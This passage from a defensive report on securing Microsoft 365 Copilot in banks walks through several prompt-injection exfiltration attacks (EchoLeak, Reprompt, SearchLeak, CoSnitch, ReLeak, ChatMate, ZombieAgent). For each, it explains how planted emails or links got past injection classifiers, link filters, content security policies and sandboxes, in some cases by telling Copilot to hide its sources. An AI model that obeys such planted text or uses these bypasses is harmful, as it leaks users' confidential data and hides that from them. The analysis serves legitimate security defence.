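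Some copilots also write and run short programs, for instance to total a column of figures or draw a chart. Such a program can contact an outside server directly, which a filter on the displayed answer can't detect. Providers therefore run the code in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet connection. The systems beneath the sandbox have to be sealed too. Ori Lahav and colleagues at the security company Rubrik used a document with hidden instructions to break out of Copilot's sandbox, an attack they named ChatMate. According to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese report of their press briefing, the sandbox itself had no connection, but the machine beneath it did. After breaking out, the attacker could type questions to the victim's Copilot and read the answers, while the victim saw only a harmless reply about the document.

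### EchoLeak, layer by layer

EchoLeak is the best-documented test of several filters at once. Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research group, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it privately. It became public in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. The attack required one email and no click. When an employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions, and put the most sensitive material from the conversation into an image's address.

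Itay Ravia of Aim Labs, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes five safeguards and how the attack got past each:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep planted instructions away from the model | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link filter | Remove external links from answers | It recognised one way of writing a Markdown link and missed another |
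| Image filter | Remove external images from answers | It had the same gap |
| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unlisted domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any outside address on request |
| Source references | Show the user which documents the answer draws on | The email asked its reader, supposedly for compliance reasons, never to refer to it |

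The safeguards made the attack harder. After beating the classifier and the link filter, the researchers still needed somebody to click a link. They switched to an image, but the content security policy blocked it. They then looked for a domain the policy allowed that would pass the request on. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service did not have this requirement. A less patient attacker might have given up earlier, but one who can test against a copy of the product has time to keep trying.

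Microsoft finished the repair on its own servers in May 2025, before the flaw became public, and customers had to do nothing. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot now strips that second style of link and embedded images from incoming outside content. The paper adds that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Excluding these communications is the stronger repair, because text that never enters the model's input cannot steer it. But it also makes Copilot ignore relevant emails, which is a serious drawback for a team whose clients are all outside the firm.

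Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had affected no customers. Customers could have done little to protect themselves before the fix, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

### The same weakness through 2026

In January 2026, researchers at the data security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. It did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) explains that the victim only had to click one link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link carried a prompt, which Copilot ran as if the victim had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard against leaking data, but The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that it covered only the first request. The researchers had Copilot perform each action twice, and the second attempt went through. Copilot then kept fetching new instructions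 from the attacker's server, even after the victim closed the chat, so nobody could tell from the original link what data the attack would take.

In June, Varonis showed that a similar link worked on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which covers an employee's email, calendar and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes two failures after the click. Copilot's filter converted dangerous formatting to plain text only once the answer was complete, and by then the browser had already loaded the image. The content security policy should still have blocked the attacker's domain, but it allowed Bing, whose image search fetches any picture address it receives. The browser could therefore reach the attacker through Bing.

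Microsoft rated SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) critical but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). A bank that patches in order of score would have given medium priority to a flaw that could expose its own mailboxes.

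CoSnitch, which Varonis disclosed in August, affected Copilot Personal when a user had connected it to services such as Gmail or Google Drive. A link again started a prompt automatically. Copilot then read the victim's email, put the contents into a web address and fetched that address with its own page-summarising feature. In a test, the researchers extracted an email containing a password. The answer contained no link or image for a filter to remove, and the browser's policy didn't apply because Microsoft's server made the request. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) adds that encoding the data first would help it get past filters that search outgoing requests for passwords. Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, at 8.8, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

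Each of these three attacks began with a link that sent Copilot the attacker's prompt as if the user had typed it, so marking outside text as data would not have helped. A copilot should run a prompt from a link only after the user has seen and confirmed it.

The researchers who found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, returned in December with ReLeak, three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot that again required only an email. They used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the three routes:

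- Copilot put data into an image address, and Bing fetched it (CVE-2026-124115).
- Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing such an address, and Microsoft's background services fetched the address while processing the file (CVE-2026-124132).
- Code that Copilot ran in its sandbox sent data straight to an outside server (CVE-2026-78501).

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that the file could leak data even after the chat had ended, and that the code got out of a sandbox that Microsoft's documentation describes as closed to outgoing traffic. Each of the three routes worked separately, but the researchers did not demonstrate them all in one attack. Microsoft has patched all three. When the report came out, two of the three catalogue entries were still empty, so customers had to rely on the researchers' account for the details.

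Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato and Varonis both sell security products and profit from alarm, but Microsoft issued a patch in every case, so the flaws were real. Neither company knows of a theft through CoSnitch or ReLeak, and Harper, in *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*, found no reports of one through Reprompt. This is only moderately reassuring, because the outgoing request in CoSnitch looked like any other request Copilot makes to read a page for a user, and a bank's own monitoring would probably have missed a theft.

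### Trusted services that fetch addresses

The table shows which machine contacted the attacker in each case, and how long Microsoft took. Copirate is the preview-pane attack that used fonts.

| Flaw | What contacted the attacker's server | Reported to Microsoft | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A Teams service | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Copilot | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 |
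| Copirate | The user's browser or Office program | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot's page-summarising feature | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
| ChatMate | The machine beneath the code sandbox | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Bing's image search | Not published | By 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak | Bing, background file services and the code sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

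Copirate was the only case in which the user's own program contacted the attacker directly. In the other cases, the request seems to have come from Microsoft's side, where a content security policy has no effect because it applies only to the browser displaying the page. Once the browser has sent a permitted request to Bing, Bing's own code determines what happens next.

Engineers knew about this weakness, called server-side request forgery, long before copilots existed. It lets an outsider get a trusted server to make a request for them. Large providers have built address fetching into search, link previews, document conversion and many other services. Many of these services predate the copilot, and their developers had no reason to expect that an address might contain a client's secrets.

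Fixing one route therefore leaves the others open, and a new feature can add another, as the preview pane did. Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak by 15 June 2026, and within ten weeks Cato's researchers were reporting another leak through Bing. Varonis advises security teams to treat any listed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way out. A firm can check each entry on its own list by asking whether the service accepts an address as input and whether outsiders can have an account there.

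### Would a complete allowlist close the gap?

Filters on the display keep missing routes, so a single gate at the network is appealing. Every request from the copilot, its code sandbox and every service that handles its output would pass through this gate, which would block any destination not on a short list. The same rule would apply however the model had written a link, and whether the request came from an image, a font or a program.

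The argument is sound for this kind of leak if two conditions hold. First, all traffic must pass through the gate, including traffic from services that open the copilot's files hours later. Second, none of the listed destinations can forward requests to outsiders or let them read what arrives there. Bing fails the second condition, as does any domain where outsiders can rent a site.

A bank that builds its own copilot on its own servers can come close to meeting both, because it controls the machines, its list might contain only a few internal systems, and it can test each of them. A bank that rents Microsoft 365 Copilot cannot do the same. In SearchLeak, the bank's firewall would have seen an employee's browser contact Bing, which is routine. The request that carried the data to the attacker went from Microsoft's network to the attacker's without passing through the bank's. Only the provider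 can install a gate there, and customers have to take its word that the list is short. The lists that researchers have seen were not short. Embrace The Red found that Copilot's browser policies included test systems and entries that individual employees had apparently added for themselves.

Even a perfect gate blocks only traffic to the attacker's server. The false message at bunq would still have appeared in the customer's app. It would have been less dangerous without a working link, but it could have given a phone number to call. In the Marlow Print case, the copilot sends the attacker's account number to the firm's own payment system, which has to be on the list for the firm to make payments. A copilot with an email tool can send a secret through the firm's mail server, and an answer that stays inside the firm can still show a trader information meant only for the deal team.

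### What users lose

Clickable sources are the most obvious loss, and they matter for accuracy as well as convenience. An analyst may well check a figure if she can open its source in two seconds, but she often won't if she has to search for the document, so a wrong answer is more likely to end up in a client presentation.

Much of this loss is avoidable. The model can write only a reference number, which conventional software can turn into a link using its own record of the documents it retrieved. The model never writes the address, so it cannot add data to it. If the source is an outside web page, the software can also show the full domain, so the analyst sees where the link leads before she clicks. An attacker's page could still be among the sources and try to trick her into giving away a password, but loading it would no longer send the attacker the contents of her mailbox.

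These restrictions affect charts less, because the copilot can draw one from the firm's data and the application can display it from the firm's own server. Live charts from an outside market-data site won't load unless the firm adds that site to the list of approved sites. Spreadsheets need a separate check, because a formula can also request an outside address. The Hacker News mentions a flaw called CellShock, in which planted text could lead Anthropic's Claude for Excel to write formulas that sent data out of the user's file. A firm that blocks such formulas may also break legitimate ones that pull in prices. Code in a closed sandbox likewise cannot download exchange rates or a missing software library, so somebody has to supply them in advance.

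Web research is the hardest function to keep when an assistant can load only approved addresses. An analyst studying a company needs its website, the local press, regulators' notices and competitors' pages, and nobody can list them all beforehand. As a compromise, Google's and OpenAI's assistants automatically load only addresses that already appear in a public search index, which will not include an address the model has just made up from a client's data. The researcher at Embrace The Red recommends this method to Microsoft as a way to limit large-scale data theft, though not as a complete fix.

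It isn't complete because the choice of address can itself carry information. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that The Hacker News describes, used a prepared list of addresses, one for each letter and digit, and had the assistant load them in the order that spelled out the data. None of these addresses contained a secret. In general,

data leaked per request ≤ log₂(number of addresses the attacker can choose from and observe)

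measured in bits. With 1,024 such addresses, each request reveals at most 10 bits, so copying out a mailbox would take an enormous number of requests, and a simple limit on requests per task would stop it. Finance has an unusual problem here because some of its most valuable secrets are tiny. A takeover price of €14.50 a share has four digits, which takes four requests with ten addresses. Whether the takeover will go ahead at all is a single bit.

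A deal team may therefore need one copilot with no web access and a separate research copilot that cannot open deal files. The analyst then has to transfer facts between them herself.

None of the accounts of these flaws measures how much less useful the filters make a copilot, and the usual benchmarks would miss part of that loss. In AgentDojo, a copilot that gives the right answer without a link to its source gets full marks, even though the analyst has no quick way to check the answer.

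## Sensitivity labels, data loss rules and information barriers

To prevent internal leaks, a firm has to control which confidential files the copilot reads for each employee and what it repeats from them. Filters on links and images don't stop these leaks.

In another invented case, a research analyst at a bank asks her copilot for everything the bank has on Tarn Foods, a listed company. One of her colleagues is advising a bidder that plans to buy Tarn for €14.50 a share. His memo about the bid is in a SharePoint folder that he opened to the whole bank months ago so that the design team could pick up a presentation. The copilot finds and summarises the memo, so the analyst now has inside information that she must not use, even though no attacker or planted text was involved. The bank may have to stop her from publishing anything on Tarn until the bid is public.

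Suppose the bank uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, whose controls Microsoft documents in detail.

### Files that too many people can open

Microsoft confirms that Copilot searches with its user's permissions, so the memo is safe only if those permissions are right, and often they aren't. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, attributes most oversharing inside organisations to configuration mistakes, typically sites open to all staff, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* cites research by the security vendor Concentric AI, which found that the average Microsoft 365 customer overshares 16% of its business-critical data.

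Before copilots, a file shared too widely was fairly safe because nobody knew where to look. An analyst had no reason to browse a folder of presentation drafts. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who argues that companies relied on this friction to deter curious staff, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired." He says Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have seen it. This is not a measured rate, and Zenity sells protection against such disclosures.

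The direct fix is to remove the excess access. Microsoft's tools can report how many people can open each site and prompt its owner to review that access. Two quicker settings apply to a whole site. Restricted Access Control limits the site to chosen groups, whatever the permissions on individual files. Restricted Content Discovery leaves the permissions unchanged but keeps the site out of search and Copilot. The second setting is weaker because, in Microsoft's tests for *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, Copilot could still find a file on a restricted site if the user had worked with it recently. Restricted Content Discovery would still hide the memo from the analyst, who has never opened it.

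### What a label does

When Copilot cites a file or email, it shows the item's sensitivity label, such as "Highly Confidential", but the label alone doesn't keep the text out of an answer. To block it, the bank needs either encryption or a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that refers to the label. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a label's name doesn't show whether either is in place, so a bank can have many "Highly Confidential" files that Copilot will still summarise.

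A label that encrypts a file also specifies what each reader may do with it. The VIEW right lets a person read the text, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy it. Microsoft says Copilot will return the content only if the user has both. If the memo's label grants rights only to the deal team, Copilot cannot summarise it for the analyst, even if her colleague shared the folder too widely.

An encrypting label's default permissions can undo this protection. They include EXTRACT, so if the bank grants them to all staff, Copilot will summarise the encrypted memo for any employee. Removing EXTRACT prevents this, but it also stops most of the deal team from using Copilot on their own memo. The person who encrypted the memo keeps all rights to it, so they can still use Copilot on it.

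A file also does not inherit the label of the site that holds it, so a memo on a "Confidential" site may have no label. Copilot does not recognise the labels that protect Teams meetings and chats, or labels from other organisations. A draft offer from the bidder's law firm therefore has no label that Copilot can use until somebody at the bank adds one.

### Rules that exclude labelled items

DLP rules are part of Purview, Microsoft's set of data protection tools. An administrator can write a rule that stops Copilot from processing any file or email with a given label. According to Microsoft, Copilot then leaves the content out of its answer, but may still cite the item. The citation is usually helpful because a user who needs the document can open it. In the Tarn case, however, a title like "Tarn Foods: offer at 14.50" would reveal both the offer and its price.

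Even a careful refusal can reveal that confidential information exists. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a labelled email about a fictitious Project Bunny. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content because of its sensitivity. If the analyst got that reply about Tarn, she would know that the bank holds something confidential on the company, which may be enough for a trader to act on.

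The rule also does not cover calendar invites or email sent before 1 January 2025, and changes to a rule can take four hours to reach Copilot. At first the rule covered only files in SharePoint and OneDrive, because Microsoft's servers looked up a file's label through its online address. Topedia's *Microsoft Purview DLP restrictions for Copilot will soon cover additional storage locations* (2026) reported an extension to other storage locations. According to itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, Word, Excel and PowerPoint now read the label from the file and pass it on, so the rule also covers files stored on a laptop.

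A preview option in Microsoft 365 Copilot excludes emails from outside senders, whatever their label. Topedia's *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* reports that Copilot then answers from internal sources only. In the Marlow Print case, the option would exclude the attacker's email but also the supplier's invoice email, so a payments team could hardly use it.

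A DLP rule written for Copilot restricts only Copilot, which matters to a bank whose staff use several assistants. In May 2026 Microsoft asked ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini Enterprise and Claude Enterprise to summarise a labelled SharePoint file that a DLP rule blocked for Copilot, and Microsoft reports that all three had access to it. Microsoft has an interest in this result, but it is unsurprising given the rule's scope. Encryption worked better, since none of the three could decrypt an ordinary encrypted file, although Claude decrypted a "content preview" in a related test. Encryption also failed once a file was open in Excel, where the ChatGPT and Claude add-ins summarised text that the label did not allow them to extract.

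### Account numbers, card numbers and redaction

DLP rules can also look for recognisable patterns, which helps when data hasn't been labelled. A payment card number has a typical length, and its last digit is a checksum calculated from the others. A detector can repeat the calculation, but one random string of digits in ten will pass. A bank's records are full of long reference numbers, so a detector that relied on this checksum alone would raise a lot of false alarms. Good detectors also look for nearby words, such as "expiry". The two check digits in an international bank account number (IBAN) are stricter than the card checksum, and only about one random string in 97 passes.

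Microsoft says Copilot checks for these patterns only in text that the user types into the prompt. If it finds a match, Copilot either refuses to answer or answers without searching the web, depending on the rule. The check doesn't cover files that the user uploads with the prompt or files that Copilot retrieves, and in Microsoft's May test Copilot read an unlabelled file that contained such numbers. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a planned control that would close part of this gap by excluding unlabelled items that Purview has already classified as sensitive. The control would apply only to answers in Copilot Cowork, and Microsoft expects it in January 2027.

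A rule on prompts can even make payments riskier. Suppose the payments analyst copies Marlow Print's account number from the firm's own supplier record into her request. A rule against account numbers would block the request. If she leaves the number out, the request goes through, but the copilot then has to find a number in the email thread, which contains the attacker's account number.

Redaction is less disruptive than blocking. Software replaces the sensitive parts of a text with placeholders before the model reads it, and can restore the real values in the answer for a user who is allowed to see them. This works well for account numbers, because a model can usually summarise a payment history without them. Redaction protects the memo poorly, because the analyst will still know which company it means if the software removes Tarn's name and the price but leaves "the country's second-largest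 maker of frozen fish".

Microsoft's documentation from April 2026 lists only blocking actions for Copilot, with no redaction and no check on the text of the answer. Purview can recognise sensitive patterns in answers and report them to administrators, but by then the user may have read the answer. No list of patterns would catch a good paraphrase. Even if the bank added the deal's code name to its list, Copilot could still write that "a trade buyer is close to an agreed offer."

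### Labels on summaries and new files

When Copilot draws on several labelled sources, its answer shows the label with the highest priority, normally the most restrictive, and any new file it creates gets the same label. In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot turn a conversation about a fictional acquisition into a Word report, which was labelled Highly Confidential without him choosing a label. He says that since a release on 1 July 2026, all files generated by Microsoft 365 Copilot inherit the highest label in the data used. He calls this "classification by provenance, not a fresh judgement of the content."

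Labeling mistakes in the sources therefore carry over. If the Tarn memo has no label, neither the answer nor a report based on the answer will inherit one from it. Inheritance can also restrict harmless content. An overview of the food industry that takes one harmless sentence from a Highly Confidential file becomes Highly Confidential, and a DLP rule may then keep it out of everyone's answers.

Inheritance replaces a lower-priority label, even one a person chose, but never a higher one. If Copilot can't apply the inherited label to a document, it doesn't add the text. The user can change the label afterwards, or remove it if the bank doesn't make labels mandatory. Labels apply to whole files and emails, so if the analyst retypes a sentence from the answer in a message to a client, the label doesn't carry over.

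### Information barriers

Banks separated deal advisers from traders long before they had copilots. Microsoft's information barriers do this by assigning employees to segments and blocking contact and file sharing between segments that must stay apart. They work in Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, but Microsoft says they cannot restrict email. If somebody mistakenly forwards a memo to an analyst in a blocked segment, the barrier does not stop the email, and Copilot can find the memo in her mailbox.

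Microsoft's *Use information barriers with SharePoint* explains that a SharePoint site's protection depends on its mode. On an Explicit site, a user needs both ordinary permission and membership of a segment that matches the site's. An Open site has no segment, and a user needs only ordinary permission. If the deal adviser belongs to a segment and creates the site himself, SharePoint makes it Explicit. If an administrator creates it from the admin centre, it starts as Open. If someone then carelessly shares the memo with a user outside the adviser's segment, that user can open it on the Open site but not on the Explicit one.

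The mode also matters when people change jobs. An adviser who moves from the deal team to the trading desk loses access to the team's site once his segment changes if the site is Explicit, but keeps access until somebody removes him if it is Open.

It is less clear how well this carries over to Copilot, because Microsoft does not include information barriers in its table of Purview capabilities that Copilot supports. An Explicit site should still be safe, because Copilot can't read what its user can't open, but a bank should test this before relying on it. Channel Agent, a related assistant that answers questions in a Teams channel, does not support barriers, and Microsoft warns that it may return information that crosses them. The agent also ignores DLP rules for labelled files and checks only the asker's permissions, although the whole channel can see the reply. *Control 4.7*, part of a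 governance guide for financial firms, adds that barriers do not work in Copilot's Pages and Notebooks.

### Where each control would stop the memo

| Stage | Control | It works if | It misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Folder permissions | Only the deal team can open the folder | Copies in other folders and in email |
| Search | Information barrier | The site has the deal team's segment | Open sites and email |
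| Reading | Label with encryption | Only the deal team has rights to the file | A memo that nobody labelled |
| Reading | DLP rule | The memo has a label that the rule names | An unlabelled memo, and the title of a labelled one |
| Answer | Output check | The answer contains a listed name or pattern | A paraphrase |

Banks keep lists of companies on which they hold inside information. An output check that blocked every answer mentioning a listed company would block every answer to the analyst's question about Tarn, including a summary of last week's newspapers. She would lose the public material and learn that something is going on.

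Checking which files the answer drew on would be better, because it would catch a paraphrase. Some research systems do something close to this by carrying confidentiality labels through a whole task. The software could then leave out the memo and answer from the other sources without saying so. Users should be told when a detector blocks a client's email, but the barrier around a deal memo is meant to prevent any mention of it. Permissions and Explicit sites can do that, so they are a better first choice for deal files than a DLP rule that leaves a citation behind.

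### How often labels and rules are wrong

Microsoft's documentation gives no figures for how many files have the wrong label or how many harmless requests a DLP rule blocks. Concentric AI's 16% figure measures sharing instead. From January 2027, Microsoft plans to reclassify old data when its classifiers improve and to offer built-in patterns that need less manual tuning, which suggests that it sees room for improvement.

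A bank can measure its own error rates. Purview can run a rule in simulation, which shows what it would have blocked, and staff can review a sample of those cases. Missing labels are harder because they are rare and spread over millions of files. If reviewers open 300 unlabelled files at random and find no deal material, the true share could still be about 1%:

upper limit (95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ files checked = 3 ÷ 300 = 1%

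In a store of two million unlabelled files, that would allow up to 20,000 to contain deal material. Starting with the deal team's sites makes more sense, because a missing label is more likely there and does more damage.

False blocks are easier to notice because the user gets a message. Redmond (2026), in *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages*, reports that a bank can now add its own compliance link to that message, which an analyst who thinks the block is wrong can use to seek help.

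### The CW1226324 fault

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where organisations had DLP rules meant to prevent this. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324 and attributed it to a "code issue". Other folders do not seem to have been affected.

Microsoft dates the fault from 21 January. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros says customers first reported it that day, while the technology news site The Stack found it unclear whether the date refers to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule. Microsoft issued its first alert on 3 February. It found the cause and began to deploy a repair within three hours, but the repair had still not reached some customers on 19 February. The alert mentioned only Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", which may be why it drew little attention until BleepingComputer reported on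 it two weeks later. The fault also appeared on a support dashboard for the National Health Service in England, which said that patient information had not been exposed, according to GMX.

Microsoft told The Stack that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren’t already authorized to see." That is plausible, since people may read emails they wrote themselves. But a DLP rule of this kind also keeps confidential text out of the model's input, where a planted email could direct the copilot to send it elsewhere, as EchoLeak had shown the year before. While the fault lasted, such an attack could have reached an adviser's sent emails about a deal. There is no report that anyone exploited this, but Microsoft did not answer The Stack's question about whether any data had left an organisation.

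The other controls would have done little to help. Permissions don't keep a user out of her own mailbox, and neither does encryption, because a person who encrypts an email keeps the right to extract its text. Restricted Content Discovery covers only SharePoint sites, and information barriers don't cover email. The DLP rule was the only one of these controls that could have protected sent mail, and customers couldn't fix it themselves.

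They could have noticed the fault sooner. Microsoft advises customers to use audit records and reports to check that restricted content no longer appears in Copilot. A bank can go further and repeat the Project Bunny test every day. It puts a labelled email about an invented project in each folder of a test mailbox. A script then asks Copilot about the project and raises an alarm if any of the content comes back. If the fault had affected the test mailbox, the email in Sent Items would have revealed it within a day.

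## Establishing where emails and documents came from

Labels and permissions determine who may read a file, but they don't show whether the file is genuine. In the Marlow Print thread, the copilot finds a different account number in each of two emails, and the firm needs a way to check whether each email is genuine.

People easily confuse three questions about an email or document: who sent or wrote it, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether it is true. Provenance, the recorded origin of a piece of content, can help answer the first two, provided nobody can forge the record. The table shows how much each common technique establishes.

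| Technique | Who sent or wrote it? | Has anyone changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Which domain authorised the sending server | Not checked |
| DKIM | Which domain signed the email | Detects changes to the signed parts |
| DMARC | Whether the domain in the From line authorised the email | Only if the pass relies on DKIM |
| Edit history in a document store | Which account saved each version | Yes, while the file stays in the store |
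| Digital signature on a file | Who held the signing key | Detects changes after signing |
| C2PA content credential | Which person, company or device signed the record | Detects changes after signing |
| Citation in a copilot's answer | Which document the answer refers to | Only if it points to a fixed version |

None of these techniques shows that a text is true. To find out whether Marlow Print has changed banks, someone has to check a source other than the email, for example by calling a phone number the firm already has on file.

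### How email authentication works

An email has two sender addresses. The recipient sees the one in the From line, and mail servers use the other, the return address, to report failed deliveries. The sender's software fills in both and can enter somebody else's domain (the part of the address after the @ sign). Kitterman (2014) notes in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* that the older email protocols do not restrict this.

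When an email from Marlow Print arrives, the firm's mail server can run three checks:

1. SPF: Marlow Print publishes a list of the servers that may send mail for its domain. The firm's server looks up the domain in the return address and checks that the sending server is on its list.
2. DKIM: Marlow Print's server signs the email with a private key that only Marlow Print should hold. The firm's server checks the signature with a matching public key that Marlow Print publishes. If somebody changed the signed parts on the way, the check fails.
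3. DMARC: The firm's server compares the domains that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the From line. At least one has to match.

The comparison is necessary because criminals own domains too. Herr and Levine, in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, point out that anyone can publish an SPF list for their own domain, or sign an email with their own key, and get a pass. DKIM in particular was never meant to identify the author. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, treat the signer and the purported author as separate matters. If the sender's domain has published a DMARC record, the rule is

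DMARC pass = (SPF passes and its domain matches the From line) or (DKIM passes and its domain matches the From line)

Most domain owners accept a relaxed match, in which two subdomains of the same organisation count as matching. The owner also states in the DMARC record whether receivers should take no action on mail that fails, quarantine it or reject it. According to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), the current version came out on 20 May 2026 and put DMARC on the track to becoming a full internet standard.

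A pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for this email. The check doesn't cover the part of the address before the @ sign, so it can't distinguish Marlow Print's finance director from a temporary worker. Herr and Levine add that a pass doesn't mean an email is safe or desirable.

A forged email can also pass. If Marlow Print's SPF list includes a mailing company that doesn't stop one customer from sending as another, another customer may be able to send email that passes the check as Marlow Print's. The DMARC working group discussed removing SPF from the standard but couldn't agree.

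The copilot benefits from these checks only if the software passes it the results. Mail servers normally write the results in a header that users don't see, and a search system that keeps only the sender's name and the body of the email discards that header.

### Three versions of the attacker's email

Suppose first that the attacker forges the sender by putting Marlow Print's real domain in the From line and sending the email from his own server. SPF may pass for his own domain in the return address, but that domain doesn't match the From line. He also can't sign the email as Marlow Print without its private key, so DMARC fails. If Marlow Print has asked receivers to reject such mail, the email will probably never reach the analyst's inbox. If it has asked them to do nothing, the email may arrive as usual, and the copilot can retrieve it. If Marlow Print has no DMARC record, the result is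 "none", which software should treat as unverified.

A more careful attacker registers a lookalike domain, such as the real one with an added hyphen. He owns it, so he can set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and his email passes all three checks. Herr and Levine state that DMARC does not cover visually similar domains. It also doesn't cover the display name, the free text next to the address, where anyone can write "Marlow Print Accounts".

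The firm can catch a lookalike domain by comparing the authenticated domain with the one in its own supplier record. Ordinary code can compare them character by character and detect even an added hyphen. The firm should query a mismatch rather than block the email automatically, because a real supplier may have changed its name or started sending invoices through an accounting service.

In the worst case, the attacker has stolen the password to Marlow Print's real mailbox and replies in the existing thread with the new account number. Marlow Print's own server sends and signs the email, so SPF, DKIM and DMARC all pass, and the domain matches the supplier record. The earlier messages in the thread are genuine.

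| Attacker's email | DMARC result | Domain in the supplier record? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | Fail, or "none" if Marlow Print has no record | Yes | DMARC, if Marlow Print uses it |
| Lookalike domain | Pass | No | Comparison with the supplier record |
| Stolen mailbox | Pass | Yes | A check outside email |

An email that fails authentication is suspicious, but passing isn't enough evidence for a change of bank details. The firm needs a separate rule on which sources may supply an account number for a payment. It also shouldn't confirm the change by replying to the email, since the attacker would answer if the email were fraudulent.

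### Forwarded and quoted mail

Genuine emails fail these checks too, usually because another server relayed them. Herr and Levine give the example of an association's role address that forwards mail to whoever currently heads finance. The forwarding server isn't on the original sender's list of authorized servers, so SPF usually fails. A DKIM signature generally survives simple forwarding, but mailing lists often add a footer or change the subject, which can break it.

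Mailing lists have adapted by putting their own address in the From line. The email then passes DMARC, but this only verifies who runs the list, not who wrote the message. Engineers designed the ARC protocol to carry authentication results through such relays, but neither ARC nor any of its rivals is widely used. For these reasons, the standard says receivers must not reject an email only because it fails DMARC and the sender's domain has a reject policy. A receiver with no other evidence should quarantine the email instead. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail.

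A firm faces the same choice when it decides what its copilot may read. Suppose 1% of the 200,000 emails a bank receives each day are legitimate but fail DMARC. If the copilot ignored every failed email, it would miss 2,000 legitimate ones a day, twice as many as the detector in the earlier example would wrongly flag. The bank would lose less by letting the copilot summarise failed emails with a visible note that the sender is unverified.

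If a colleague forwards the attacker's email to the analyst by hand, the new email comes from inside the firm and passes every check, although an outsider wrote most of the text. Authentication covers only the newest message, not the older ones quoted below it. Whoever sends an email can edit the quoted text or invent an entire earlier exchange in which the supplier announced its new bank. Software should look up each quoted message in the firm's mail archive and treat any it can't find as unverified.

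### Edit history and signatures on files

SharePoint and similar document stores record which account saved each version of a file, and when. This record is fairly reliable because the store writes it and users can't change it by editing the file. The "author" field inside a Word or PDF file is much weaker evidence, since anyone can type a name there.

A file's edit history begins when the file enters the document store. If an analyst saves an attachment from an attacker's email in a SharePoint folder, SharePoint lists her as its creator, and a copilot that trusts files from colleagues will trust this one. To prevent this, the firm's software would have to record that the file arrived by email and who sent it, and keep that record with every copy.

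A digital signature travels inside the file. The signer's software calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key. The recipient's software recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two. An outside company issues a certificate stating whose key it is. If Marlow Print's accounting system signs each invoice with a key that its mail system cannot use, an attacker who gets into the mailbox cannot sign a false invoice. This helps only if the firm expects a signature on every invoice from Marlow Print, and most firms still receive many unsigned invoices.

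People can add content to a PDF after someone signs it, so the software has to check that the digital signature covers the current version of the file. Some e-signing services seal documents with their own certificate, and proof of the signer's identity then depends on the service's checks, which may consist only of emailing a link. A signature covers a whole file, but a copilot's search returns passages. The software therefore has to verify the signature when it first processes the file and store the result with each passage.

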